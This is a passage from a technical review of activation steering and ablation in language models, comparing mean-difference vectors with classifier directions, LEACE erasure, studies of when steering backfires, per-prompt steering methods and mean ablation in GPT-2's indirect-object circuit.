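
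The second coordinate contains no information about truth, but it reveals how much of the first is due to sentiment. Subtracting 0.8·x₂ from x₁ leaves T + 0.6·e. The best classifier therefore uses the direction w = (1, −0.8), which is 39 degrees away from δ. If s and e follow a normal distribution, this classifier is right about 95% of the time, while one that uses δ is right about 84% of the time. The general formula is

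w = Σ⁻¹δ

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations within each class. Statisticians call this linear discriminant analysis, and it goes back to Fisher in 1936.

δ is the better choice for steering. A true and a false statement with the same s and e differ by exactly (2, 0), so adding δ turns one into the other. The multiple of w that changes the classifier's score by the same amount is about (1.22, −0.98). Adding it raises x₁ by only 1.22 and also makes the statement's sentiment more negative by almost a standard deviation.

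Erasure needs both directions. For two classes with overall mean μ, the LEACE formula reduces to

x′ = x − δ · [w·(x − μ)] / (w·δ)

LEACE moves each activation along δ by an amount measured along w. A common shortcut in steering uses δ for both, which projects the activation onto the space perpendicular to δ. In the example, this projection sets x₁ to zero for every statement, which removes the sentiment in x₁ along with the truth. LEACE subtracts only T + 0.6·e from x₁ and leaves (0.8·s, s). Both edits make the class means equal, but the average squared change is 2.00 for the projection and 1.36 for LEACE.

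Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) proved in *MidSteer* that the projection coincides with LEACE for standardised activations, which have mean zero and variance 1 in every direction. In that case w and δ are parallel. They are also parallel if δ happens to lie along one of the main axes of the spread, but in general the two edits differ. Raw residual-stream activations aren't standardised, partly because their overall mean is large.

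Gaintseva and colleagues extended the idea from erasing a concept to swapping it for its opposite. The usual shortcut subtracts twice the projection, which reflects each activation across the plane at right angles to δ. In the example, this changes x₁ into −T − 0.8·s − 0.6·e. It flips truth but also reverses the link between the coordinates, so positive statements now have a lower x₁ than negative ones. Subtracting twice the LEACE edit gives −T + 0.8·s − 0.6·e, which flips truth and preserves the link.

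If the researcher knows which statements are true, the edit can be even smaller. In a post for the research group EleutherAI, Nora Belrose showed that the least disruptive erasure with known labels and balanced classes subtracts δ/2 from every true activation and adds δ/2 to every false one. In the example, the average squared change is then 1.00. Belrose also warned that an edit that depends on the label can leave traces of the label. In preliminary experiments, neural networks trained from scratch on data edited this way often predicted the concept better than networks trained on the original data.

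### Three arguments for adding the mean difference

In the two-dimensional example, δ was clearly the right vector to add because the formula for the activations was known. In a real model, nobody knows in advance which direction the later layers use. Belrose addresses this uncertainty with a worst-case argument in an earlier post for EleutherAI. Suppose the later layers compute a score β·x for truth, with β unknown, and assume only that this score, plus a suitable constant, predicts the researcher's labels better than a constant guess does. Then β·δ must be positive. If it weren't, true statements would score no higher on average than false ones, and by the same reasoning as in the LEACE proof, the score couldn't predict the labels better than a constant. Adding δ therefore raises the score for every β that meets the assumption.

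No other direction has this guarantee, because any other direction has a component at right angles to δ, and some permitted β will have a large component opposite to that component. In the example, β = (1, 3) identifies true statements with about 60% accuracy. Adding δ raises the score by 2, but adding the classifier's direction w changes it by 1 − 2.4 = −1.4, so the model would treat the statement as less true.

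The guarantee covers the sign of the effect but not its size, because β may depend on δ only very slightly. It also assumes a linear score, which the later layers of a transformer may not compute. If β were known, adding a vector in its direction would have the largest effect for a given length.

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, justify the same vector differently. They look for the single v that, when added to the negative activations, minimises their average squared distance to their positive partners, ‖a⁺ − (a⁻ + v)‖². This v is the mean of the paired differences, since the mean of any set of vectors minimises the average squared distance to them. The result holds for any data, including data where no single vector brings the pairs close together. Adding v removes a fraction of the error equal to R, the common share of the paired differences,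 so when R is low even the best v leaves most of the error.

The third argument is that adding the mean difference is the smallest affine edit that moves the mean of one class onto the mean of the other. Affine edits multiply an activation by a matrix and add a constant vector, but Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) found in *Representation Surgery* that the smallest edit meeting this condition needs no matrix.

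Their edit applies only to the class that needs changing, whereas CAA adds its vector to every prompt. True statements in the example have an average x₁ of 1, and adding δ raises that average to 3, which is higher than the x₁ of nearly all the original statements. In Llama 2 7B Chat, Im and Li found that adding the mean difference lowered the average probability of the corrigible answer by 44 percentage points on questions where the unsteered model already preferred that answer. This is one reason the effect of steering varies between prompts.

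Adding the difference in means also leaves the shape of the class's distribution unchanged. For example, suppose that along some direction false statements have mean −1 and standard deviation 2, while true ones have mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Adding 2 moves a false statement from −3 to −1, which is two standard deviations below the mean of the true statements. Singh and colleagues derived a second edit that matches the covariance too. In one dimension, it also rescales the statement's distance from its class mean by the ratio of the standard deviations, here 1/2, so the same statement moves to 0, one standard deviation below the mean of the true statements.

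Two edits, moving the male mean onto the female mean and matching the covariance as well, were tested on short online biographies, using activations to predict each person's profession. Because the activations also reveal gender, the classifier recognised some professions more reliably for one gender than for the other. With Llama 2 7B, the typical gap in recognition rates was 0.143. Moving the mean reduced it only to 0.139, while matching the covariance as well reduced it to 0.085. With GPT-2, moving the mean achieved most of the improvement, reducing the gap from 0.168 to 0.094, and matching the covariance as well reduced it to 0.070. In a third test, on sentiment in tweets written in two dialects of English, both edits reduced bias by about the same amount. How much matching the covariance helps beyond moving the mean appears to depend on the model and the data.

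### Truth in Llama 2

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, compared the mean difference with logistic regression, the usual way of training a linear classifier. They wrote simple statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" and first looked for where Llama 2 represents whether a statement is true. Using activation patching, they took a prompt containing the statement that Chicago is in Canada and replaced its activations with those from a prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago. This changed the model's true-or-false answer when they patched the city's name, the statement's last word, the full stop after it, or the very end of the prompt. They averaged activations at the full stop.

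Both kinds of classifier recognised true statements about equally well in the larger models. To compare their causal effects, Marks and Tegmark added each vector while the model judged statements about the meaning of Spanish words, a topic absent from the training statements. They scored the result so that 0 means no change in the verdict and 1 means the model called false statements true as confidently as true ones.

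| Training statements | 13B, logistic regression | 13B, mean difference | 70B, logistic regression | 70B, mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Cities, plus negated versions | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| "x is larger than y" | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| "Larger than" plus "smaller than" | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

The mean difference performs best in every comparison in the table, though some margins are small in the 70B model. Logistic regression matched or slightly beat it in two of the four 70B cases where the aim was to make true statements look false.

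The mean difference's advantage may come partly from its length. Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector so that adding it to the average false statement gave the same score on that vector's own classifier as the average true statement. This gives the logistic regression vector a length of ‖δ‖ times its cosine with δ, so it is never longer than the mean difference and is usually shorter. In the two-dimensional example, the same rule gives the vector (1.22, −0.98), which has length 1.56, while the mean difference has length 2.

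The negated statements are meant to separate truth from word association. "The city of Paris is in France" is true and pairs two closely associated words, while "The city of Paris is not in France" pairs the same words but is false. If the mean difference is truth + association for the plain statements and truth − association for the negated ones, averaging the two leaves only truth. Adding the negations improved the vector in both models. Adding "smaller than" statements made it much worse in the 13B model, which surprised Marks and Tegmark. In their plots for that model, true and false statements separated in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than", so the two mean differences would largely cancel, which may explain the drop. In the 70B model they separated in the same direction, and adding the "smaller than" statements hardly changed the result.

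A control by Marks and Tegmark makes the causal test harder to interpret. They also built a vector from nonfactual text by subtracting the mean for unlikely endings from the mean for likely ones. It scored 0.70 in the 13B model, almost as high as the vector from plain city statements. In the Spanish test, a statement's truth and its probability had a correlation of 0.95, so a vector for plausible text could produce much the same verdicts as one for truth. The score of 0.85 with negated statements is better evidence that the vector represents truth, because true negated statements tend to be less probable than false ones.

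### Comparisons across behaviours and concepts

Im and Li handled the steering vector's length by choosing the best multiplier for each method, from 0.5 to 3, on a separate set of questions. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat at layer 13 towards seven behaviours and compared the mean difference with a classifier's direction and two versions of principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction of greatest variation. On multiple-choice questions, the mean difference gave the highest average probability for each of the seven behaviours. For corrigibility it reached 86%, compared with 79% for the classifier and 64% for both versions of PCA.

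PCA can miss δ in the two-dimensional example. Because sentiment affects both coordinates, the differences between randomly paired true and false statements vary most along (1, 1), which is 45 degrees away from δ. If every difference were exactly δ, there would be no variation around the mean for PCA to find.

The results were less uniform for free-form answers. Im and Li had GPT-4 rate how strongly each answer showed the behaviour, and compared the ratings under positive and negative steering. The classifier's vector had the larger effect for three of the seven behaviours, including corrigibility, where the ratings differed by 7.58 points, compared with 2.28 for the mean difference. So although the mean difference provably minimises squared error between activations, it doesn't always have the largest effect on what the model writes.

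Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader comparison in *AXBENCH*, with 500 concepts and two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Each concept had 144 training passages, half of which contained it. They measured detection by the probability that a passage with the concept scores higher than one without it, so guessing would give 0.5. To measure steering, they had a language model give each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The final score was the harmonic mean of these ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero.

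| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The methods in the first two rows detect concepts equally well, but the mean difference steers more than twice as well, which supports the distinction between reading a concept and writing it. Vector length can't easily explain this gap, because Wu and colleagues set every direction to length 1, tried 14 steering strengths for each concept and selected the best.

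Still, 0.239 out of 2 is a poor score, and asking the model to include the concept worked far better. Wu and colleagues also introduced a method that trains one direction for both detection and steering. It scored 0.543, so a single added vector can do considerably better than the mean difference.

The training data may have made the mean difference a worse steering direction. GPT-4o-mini wrote the passages that contained the concept, and the Gemma model being steered wrote the others, so each mean difference includes the differences between the two models' prose as well as the concept. Detection was also easier than it appears from the scores, since a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914.

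In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered summaries of conversations, news stories and scientific articles, and prompting had a smaller lead over steering vectors, and sometimes none. They used thirteen newer models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters, and computed each vector from 100 pairs of contrasting texts. In the smallest Llama model, news summaries had an average sentiment score of −0.08 with a neutral prompt and 0.27 with a prompt asking for an optimistic summary. Adding the sentiment vector gave 0.20 at strength 1 and 0.79 at strength 2. The topic score was 0.14 with a neutral prompt, 0.16 with a prompt that encouraged the topic and 0.25 with the vector at strength 2.

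This is consistent with Wu and colleagues' results, because Braun and colleagues measured control separately from quality, whereas a steered answer in AXBENCH lost its score if it became incoherent. Strong steering damaged the summaries. Above strength 2, models invented facts to fit the requested sentiment, and at still higher strengths they repeated words associated with it. Prompting had almost no effect on quality. It also improved more than steering as models got larger, and matched steering in the larger models. In AXBENCH, too, the score for prompting rose from about 0.7 in the 2B model to almost 1.1 in the 9B model.

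Combining the steering vector with a prompt gave the best results. In Gemma 3 12B, shifting the average sentiment by about 0.5 in either direction required a steering strength of about 1.5 with the vector alone, but only 0.5 when the prompt asked for the same sentiment. At that lower strength, the summaries kept most of their quality.

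## Why the same averaged vector helps on some prompts and backfires on others

A steering vector can make an answer more likely on average while making it less likely on many individual prompts. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured the effect of Contrastive Activation Addition prompt by prompt, on 40 datasets and two models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. Each question offers two answers, one of which fits a behaviour such as corrigibility or a preference for immediate rewards. For each question they computed

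m = logit(fitting answer) − logit(other answer)

A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before it turns the scores into probabilities. When m is 0, the two answers are equally likely, and each increase of 1 multiplies the odds of the fitting answer by about 2.7. Tan and colleagues added the vector with seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5, fitted a line to the values of m, and called its slope steerability. On prompts with a negative slope, which they called anti-steerable, adding the vector makes the fitting answer less likely.

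Slopes varied widely within every dataset. They formed one broad hump around a high median for corrigibility and two clusters for the preference for immediate rewards. In several datasets, almost half the prompts were anti-steerable.

Some of this variation depended on the answer labels. Tan and colleagues had balanced the training questions so that A and B, or "Yes" and "No", fitted the behaviour equally often. Steering still worked better towards one label than the other, and which label it favoured varied by dataset. Suppose a vector raises the logit of B relative to A by 1 on every question, and also raises the fitting answer relative to the other by 0.5. Then m rises by 1.5 where B fits and falls by 0.5 where A fits. If each letter fits on half the prompts, the average effect is +0.5, but steering backfires on half of them and the effects form two clusters. Balancing removes the average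 difference between the letters from the vector, but adding the vector to a new prompt may still affect the two letters differently through the later layers. The labels explained a large part of the variance in slopes in some datasets and very little in others.

Behaviours that were easy to steer in Llama also tended to be easy to steer in Qwen, with a rank correlation of 0.769. Tan and colleagues concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. They also tested the vectors on prompts with added instructions encouraging or discouraging the behaviour. Steerability with and without these instructions had a rank correlation of 0.891 in Llama and 0.694 in Qwen. Vectors transferred somewhat better between settings in which the unsteered model already behaved similarly. This is a drawback because people usually want steering to produce behaviour that the model doesn't show by itself.

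### How often steering backfires

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 datasets from the same collection in Llama 2 7B Chat, and Braun's thesis extends their analysis. For each dataset they computed a vector at layer 13 from 250 pairs of prompts, added it once to each of 500 other questions, and recorded

Δm = m(steered) − m(unsteered)

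They repeated this with seven formats for the training prompts. The average Δm across datasets was positive for every format, but about a third of the individual values were negative. That share ranged from 29% to 43% depending on the format, and from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset.

In the six most steerable datasets, the average Δm was between 2.12 and 3.15, depending on the format. Even a Δm of 2.12 multiplies the odds of the fitting answer by about 8. Still, between 9.5% and 22.5% of prompts in these datasets moved the wrong way. In the six least steerable datasets, about half did, and with some formats the average effect was negative.

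A negative Δm doesn't always change the model's answer. A prompt where m falls from 6.0 to 5.9 counts the same as one where it falls from 1 to −3. A vector with random effects would also move half the prompts the wrong way, so a share of 50% doesn't mean that the vector reverses the behaviour. If the effects in a dataset are normally distributed, a share of 50% corresponds to an average effect of zero, a third to an average of 0.43 standard deviations, and 3% to 1.9. In the worst datasets, therefore, the vector has no consistent effect in either direction.

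### Predicting success from the training activations

Braun and colleagues looked for warning signs in the activations that produced the vector. One is low directional agreement, meaning a low average cosine between the differences from single training pairs and their mean, v. Datasets with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable prompts. Braun also found that a single difference was typically about twice as long as the mean in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable. If all the differences within a dataset had the same length, agreement would be about 0.5 in the best datasets and below 0.25 in the worst, and the common shares would be about 0.25 and at most 0.06. So even where steering worked well, roughly three quarters of a typical difference's squared length did not lie along the vector.

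The other sign is poor separation between the two classes of activation along the line through their means. Braun projects each activation a onto this line and gives its position as

κ = 2 · (a − μ)·v / ‖v‖²

where μ is the midpoint between the two means. The mean of the activations with the fitting answer then sits at +1 and the mean of the others at −1. The discriminability index compares the gap between the means with the spread around them:

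d′ = |mean⁺ − mean⁻| / √[(variance⁺ + variance⁻)/2]

If each class is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 on this scale, d′ is 4 and a threshold at zero classifies about 98% of activations correctly. With a standard deviation of 2, d′ is 1 and the threshold classifies about 69% correctly. Higher d′ was also associated with larger effects and fewer backfires.

Both measures require almost no extra compute. The researcher already has the activations from computing v and only needs to calculate cosines and projections from them, without running the steered model.

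Part of the correlation, however, follows almost automatically from vector length. Single differences had similar lengths across datasets, so their mean was shorter where they disagreed more. Because Braun added the mean without rescaling it, the effects on those datasets could have been smaller even if every unit of vector length worked equally well. The link with the share of backfires is more informative, because shortening a vector shrinks its effects but mostly doesn't change their signs.

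Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested such predictors on 38 datasets and six newer models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. They computed each predictor on half of a dataset and steerability on the other half, at many layers. Besides directional agreement they used a signal-to-noise ratio,

SNR = ‖v‖² / (total variance of a⁺ + total variance of a⁻)

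which counts the spread in every direction, whereas d′ counts only the spread along v. In the two-dimensional model of truth and sentiment from the previous section, d′ is 2 and SNR is 1. Adding a third coordinate of pure noise would lower SNR and leave d′ unchanged.

| Measured before steering | Correlation with steerability, lowest and highest of six models | All models, controlling for dataset | All models, controlling for layer |
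|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Directional agreement | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Intrinsic dimension of the differences | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

The intrinsic dimension estimates how many numbers are needed to locate a point in the cloud of differences, and it predicted little. Across all models, the signal-to-noise ratio correlated with steerability at 0.76, which accounts for about 58% of the variance. That is good enough for choosing a layer or giving up on a behaviour early. But each predictor is one number per dataset and layer, so it can't be used to predict which prompts will backfire.

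To test what the ratio measures, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations from a known behaviour direction and a random selection of other, overlapping directions. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between the mean difference and the known direction. Its correlation with the number of other active directions was only −0.33, and the ratio was unrelated to how much the directions overlapped. A high ratio therefore indicated that the mean difference was close to the known direction. The experiment assumes that a single right direction exists, which is its most doubtful assumption for real behaviours.

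Geometry also gives some indication of how steerable a single sparse autoencoder feature is. In the clearest case reported in *Look Before You Steer* (2026), features whose largest cosine similarity with another feature was higher tended to be less steerable (rank correlation −0.49).

Bas and Novak (2025) report one apparent counterexample in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, had GPT-4.1 score the free-form answers, and found a correlation of −0.045 between separation and success. However, they measured separation as a raw difference between positive and negative examples, without accounting for the spread around each mean, so their measure isn't comparable to d′. They also scored how much of the trait the steered answers showed, while the other studies scored how much steering changed the model's preference. Their result shows that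 a large raw difference is a poor predictor of success. It is still unclear whether d′ or directional agreement would predict success in free-form text, since the studies that support them used fixed answer options.

### Different vectors with similar results

The seven prompt formats used different combinations of a filled-in answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. Vectors for the same behaviour from different formats had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, with the highest between formats that shared most of these elements. Yet no format clearly outperformed the others, and datasets that were easy to steer with one format's vector were usually easy to steer with another's, with correlations often above 0.8.

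Sampling error can't explain the low cosines between formats. When Braun and colleagues drew new samples of 200 to 500 training activations in the same format, the resulting vectors had cosines above 0.99 with one another. With only 5 to 30, vectors from the same format varied so much that differences between formats couldn't be detected. A researcher who compares two formats using ten examples each may therefore be seeing only sampling error. With 250 examples, the differences between formats are real, and collecting more questions of the same kind won't remove them or stop the vector from backfiring on some prompts.

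If each behaviour had one true direction and the vectors from every format pointed along it, their cosines would be close to 1. Even with lower cosines, the vectors could share a small component that changes the model's behaviour and differ only in parts that have no effect. For example, suppose the later layers respond only to the first coordinate of an activation. The vectors (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 2) have a cosine of 0.2, but adding either one raises that coordinate by 1, so their effects are identical.

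In Braun's comparison, the correlations between formats were much more mixed across prompts than across datasets, and some were negative. Two vectors should help and hurt the same prompts if only their shared component matters, so at least some of their differences must affect the output. Braun interprets this to mean that each format gives a different straight-line approximation to a curved representation. Alternatively, several distinct properties, such as a willingness to accept changes and a tendency to say yes, may all raise the score on the same questionnaire.

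Directional agreement can rank behaviours within a prompt format, but it is a bad basis for choosing between formats. Instructions and worked examples made the training differences agree much more closely. With instructions and no filled-in answer, ten pairs were enough for a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the full vector in most datasets. But steering with these vectors was no more reliable, probably because encouraging and discouraging text adds much the same contrast to every pair. This raises the agreement whether or not the model represents the behaviour consistently. However, all the tests used the plain question format, which may have favoured vectors from similar prompts.

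### Differences between models

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested three other methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. One was the function vector, the sum of averaged attention-head outputs that Todd and colleagues had used on GPT-J. Another was the task vector, which copies the residual stream from a few-shot prompt into a new prompt. They gave each model prompts with no worked examples and measured how much of its five-example accuracy each method could recover, on eleven tasks such as antonyms, capitals and translation.

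| Share of model and task combinations that reached | 50% of five-example accuracy | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, original settings | 47% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings found | 76% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 35% | 16% |

The second row is generous, because it takes the best layer, strength and number of heads for every combination.

Function vectors were originally based on the assumption that a handful of heads carries a task. In Mistral 7B, the vector for naming capitals began to work only with 128 heads, about a tenth of the total, and kept improving up to 512. Translation out of English also needed more heads than the other tasks. The third method, DoLa, compares the model's final predictions with those of an earlier layer, on the assumption that factual knowledge builds up gradually through the layers. Da Silva and colleagues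 found instead that right and wrong answers both stayed improbable until the same late layer and then became more probable together, so comparing with the earlier layer did little to separate them. DoLa almost never improved results on questions about common misconceptions, except in the first Llama, where its inventors had tested it, and in Pythia.

None of these methods is Contrastive Activation Addition, so the results don't overturn Tan and colleagues' finding that steerability depends mostly on the dataset. But they tested only two chat models, and the choice of model clearly matters with function vectors. Da Silva and colleagues checked whether number of heads, vocabulary size, attention type or pretraining stages explained the differences between models, and found no convincing pattern.

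### Why the vector fails

One possible explanation is that a dataset meant to test a single behaviour may contain questions that test several, so averaging mixes their directions. The agreement between Tan and colleagues' two models fits this explanation, since the models shared only the datasets and perhaps some training text. Braun argues that better training data would not help, since seven prompt formats all failed on the same behaviours. But every format used the same questions, so the experiment shows that rewording the text around the questions doesn't help, not whether a cleaner set of questions would.

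Braun favours an explanation based on how the model represents the behaviour. Steering adds the same v to every activation, but for some behaviours there may be no single shift that turns every "no" activation into a "yes" activation. Braun found that the lengths of the differences varied no more, relative to their mean, in unsteerable datasets than in steerable ones, so the problem is in their directions. Braun acknowledges that this evidence is correlational. Low agreement can also arise when the representation is linear. Suppose every difference contains the same behaviour component of length 1, plus a letter component of length 2 that points one way when A fits and the opposite way when B fits. In a balanced dataset the letter components cancel and the mean is exactly the behaviour component, but each difference has a cosine of only 1/√5, or about 0.45, with it. This is close to the agreement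 in Braun's best datasets. Computing the agreement separately for questions where A fits and questions where B fits would show how much of the disagreement comes from the letters.

Braun found that linear classifiers separated the two classes with little or no overlap, even in datasets where the classes overlapped along v. This doesn't establish that the behaviour has a clean direction that averaging misses, because the classifiers were trained and tested on the same 1,000 activations, each with 4,096 entries. With more dimensions than examples, a linear classifier can separate almost any labelling, including a random one.

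A prompt may also leave little room for improvement. Raising m by 2 takes a probability from 0.50 to 0.88, but from 0.98 only to 0.997. This limit can make an effect look small but can't make it negative. A negative effect can occur if the vector overshoots, pushing an activation that already has the property beyond the range where later layers respond normally. This would fit Im and Li's finding that the mean difference backfired on questions where the model already preferred the corrigible answer. Bas and Novak found that the score for a trait typically rose at low strengths, peaked and then fell, while coherence fell throughout. If prompts peak at different strengths, one multiplier will be too weak for some and too strong for others. Testing several small strengths on a prompt would distinguish overshooting from a wrong direction, because a wrong direction lowers the score from the start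 rather than after an initial rise.

Finally, the same intervention can count as a success or a failure depending on how answers are scored. *IDEEA* reports a test on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Adding a single mean difference at selected attention heads raised Llama 2 7B's share of true answers from 93.7% to 95.7%. But "I have no comment" counts as true, and the share of uninformative answers also rose, from 37% to 45%. A score that multiplies truth by informativeness fell from 0.567 to 0.509.

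The labels explain some of the backfires, and overshooting probably explains others. The case for a nonlinear representation is weaker than the thesis suggests. But if the representation is nonlinear, an intervention that changes direction from prompt to prompt should do better than any fixed vector, which follows less clearly from the other two explanations.

### Making the intervention depend on the prompt

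The smallest change is conditional steering, which adds v only if the prompt's activation passes a test, such as resembling the activations of prompts that need correcting. Bas and Novak mention one such method, Conditional Activation Steering, and another that adjusts the steering strength to the input. These methods can prevent overshooting on prompts that already show the behaviour, but they can't make v work on a prompt for which it points the wrong way.

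An affine map, Wx + b, goes further, because its shift, (W − I)x + b, depends on where the activation starts. Take the earlier example in which one class has mean −1 and standard deviation 2 along some direction, and the target class has mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The map that matches both is

x′ = 1 + (x + 1)/2

A transport map, which carries one distribution onto another, can move different activations by different amounts. For example, it might move an activation at −3 up by 3 and one at 1 up by 1, leave one at 3 alone, and move one at 5 down by 1. Adding the difference in means would move all four up by 2. Singh and colleagues' covariance-matching edit is a transport map, and how much it improved on shifting the mean depended on the model and the data.

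*IDEEA* still steers by simple addition, but it chooses the vector from several. At each selected attention head, it sorts the activations for true answers into two to six clusters and does the same for false answers. It then pairs the clusters so that the vectors from false to true point in similar directions. On a new prompt, one variant adds the vector best aligned with the current activation, and another adds the nearest cluster's vector. The table compares the first variant with three alternatives on TruthfulQA, using truth multiplied by informativeness as the score. Spectral editing passes activations through a fixed linear map, so its shifts also vary with the input.

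| Model | Unsteered | One mean difference, whole layer | One mean difference, selected heads | Spectral editing | Vector chosen per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.567 | 0.757 | 0.509 | 0.873 | 0.785 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.706 | 0.747 | 0.752 | 0.835 | 0.792 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.777 | 0.770 | 0.810 | 0.785 | 0.798 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.689 | 0.704 | 0.681 | 0.727 | 0.815 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.585 | 0.694 | 0.770 | 0.749 | 0.749 |
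| Gemma 2 2B | 0.279 | 0.294 | 0.463 | 0.271 | 0.572 |
| Average gain | | 10.8% | 16.2% | 17.4% | 34.2% |

Comparing the third and fifth columns of scores comes closest to isolating the effect of the choice of vector, because both methods work on attention heads and use differences of means. Choosing a vector per input roughly doubled the average gain. Its lead over spectral editing is less secure because most of it comes from Gemma 2 2B, which started from a very low score. Over the other five models, the average gains are about 20% for the chosen vectors and 21% for spectral editing. These scores are averages, so they don't show how many questions steering made worse.

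The benefit varied on other tasks. In Llama 3 8B, the first variant turned left-leaning statements into right-leaning ones 50.6% of the time, compared with 45.6% for a single mean difference added to the whole layer and 12.0% without steering. Another task used a game about dividing money, and the aim was to instil traits such as selfishness or a dislike of inequality. There, the second variant did only slightly better than a single mean difference at selected heads, and the first did slightly worse.

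Making the method more flexible sometimes lowered its TruthfulQA score. Letting it combine any false cluster with any true cluster reduced the score by 0.033 on average compared with the nearest-cluster variant, and letting the number of clusters differ between true and false answers reduced it by another 0.041. Each cluster contains only part of the data, so its mean is noisier than the overall mean, and a more flexible method can fit that noise.

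Another option is to compute a new vector for each prompt instead of averaging across prompts. *Nudging Hidden States* (2026) does this for models that answer questions about audio recordings. The method runs the model on a question with and without an instruction to reason step by step, then uses the difference between the two activations to steer the answer to that same question. A vector made this way keeps what is specific to the prompt, but it also keeps every incidental effect of the instruction on that prompt. Because the extra passes through the model for every question take so much compute, the paper also introduces a less demanding alternative, a single difference in means computed once from a separate set of spoken questions.

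## Mean ablation: replacing a component with its average

Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average, whereas steering adds an average to what the model computes on a prompt. Whether the component then seems necessary depends on what the average still contains.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, put mean ablation and its main alternatives into one notation. Let A(x) be the output of a component, such as an attention head, on prompt x. Let M(x) be the model's normal prediction, and M(x; a) its prediction when the researcher sets the component's output to a. The ablation loss gap is

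Δ = average over prompts x of L(M(x; a), M(x))

where L measures how far the new prediction is from the original one. Li and Janson used the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens and is zero if they are identical. Because the comparison is with the model's own prediction, an ablation that corrects a mistake also counts as a loss. The methods differ only in the choice of a.

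| Method | Replacement a | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | What happens if the component adds nothing? |
| Mean ablation | Average of A(x′) over a set of prompts, the reference distribution | How much does the model depend on the component's variation across these prompts? |
| Resample ablation | A(x′) for one randomly chosen prompt x′ | What happens if the component behaves as it would on another prompt? |
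| Optimal ablation | The constant a* that minimises Δ | How well could the model do with no information about the prompt from this component? |

In all four methods, the replacement is independent of the current prompt, which Li and Janson call total ablation.

### What a constant removes

If Ā is a component's average output, its output on any prompt is

A(x) = Ā + [A(x) − Ā]

Mean ablation removes the activation's deviation from its average, Ā, but keeps Ā itself, while zero ablation removes both. The difference matters because later layers may depend on Ā, even though it carries no information about the prompt.

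Suppose one entry of a head's output is 6 when the right answer is "yes" and 4 when it is "no", and the two cases are equally common. The later layers subtract 5, double the result and use it as the log-odds of "yes". The unablated model gives "yes" a probability of 0.88 in the first case and 0.12 in the second.

| Replacement | Probability of "yes" | Loss gap Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.00005 on every prompt | 4.63 |
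| Mean (5) | 0.50 on every prompt | 0.33 |
| Resampled (4 or 6) | 0.12 or 0.88, whatever the prompt | 0.76 |
| Optimal (also 5) | 0.50 on every prompt | 0.33 |

Replacing the component with its mean makes the model give "yes" and "no" about equal probability, which is reasonable when it has no information about which kind of prompt it was given. Replacing the component with zero makes the model put almost all of its probability on "no" for every prompt, because the later layers still subtract 5.

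In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) chose mean ablation partly because zero ablation gave noisy results in GPT-2 small. They suggested that later parts of the model use a component's average output as an implicit bias term.

Mean ablation measures only the variation within the reference distribution. If a head's output were 6 on every prompt in the set, replacing it with its mean would change nothing, even if the model depended heavily on that 6. The method also doesn't separate different kinds of variation, so ablating a polysemantic neuron removes its information about every property it responds to.

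### Changing the names: the indirect-object task

Wang and colleagues used mean ablation to study how GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 144 attention heads, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. The model gave the right name a higher score than the other in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, describe the circuit that Wang and colleagues found as the most studied in any language model.

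The circuit has 26 heads, and its main steps are to find the names, discard the repeated one and copy the other. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and write a signal that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes name mover heads attend less to "John". They therefore attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

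To ablate a head, Wang and colleagues averaged its output over sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". These have the same structure as the task sentences but no repeated name and no single right answer. Every task sentence repeats a name, so if they had averaged over those, the average output of a duplicate token head would still contain the signal for a repeat.

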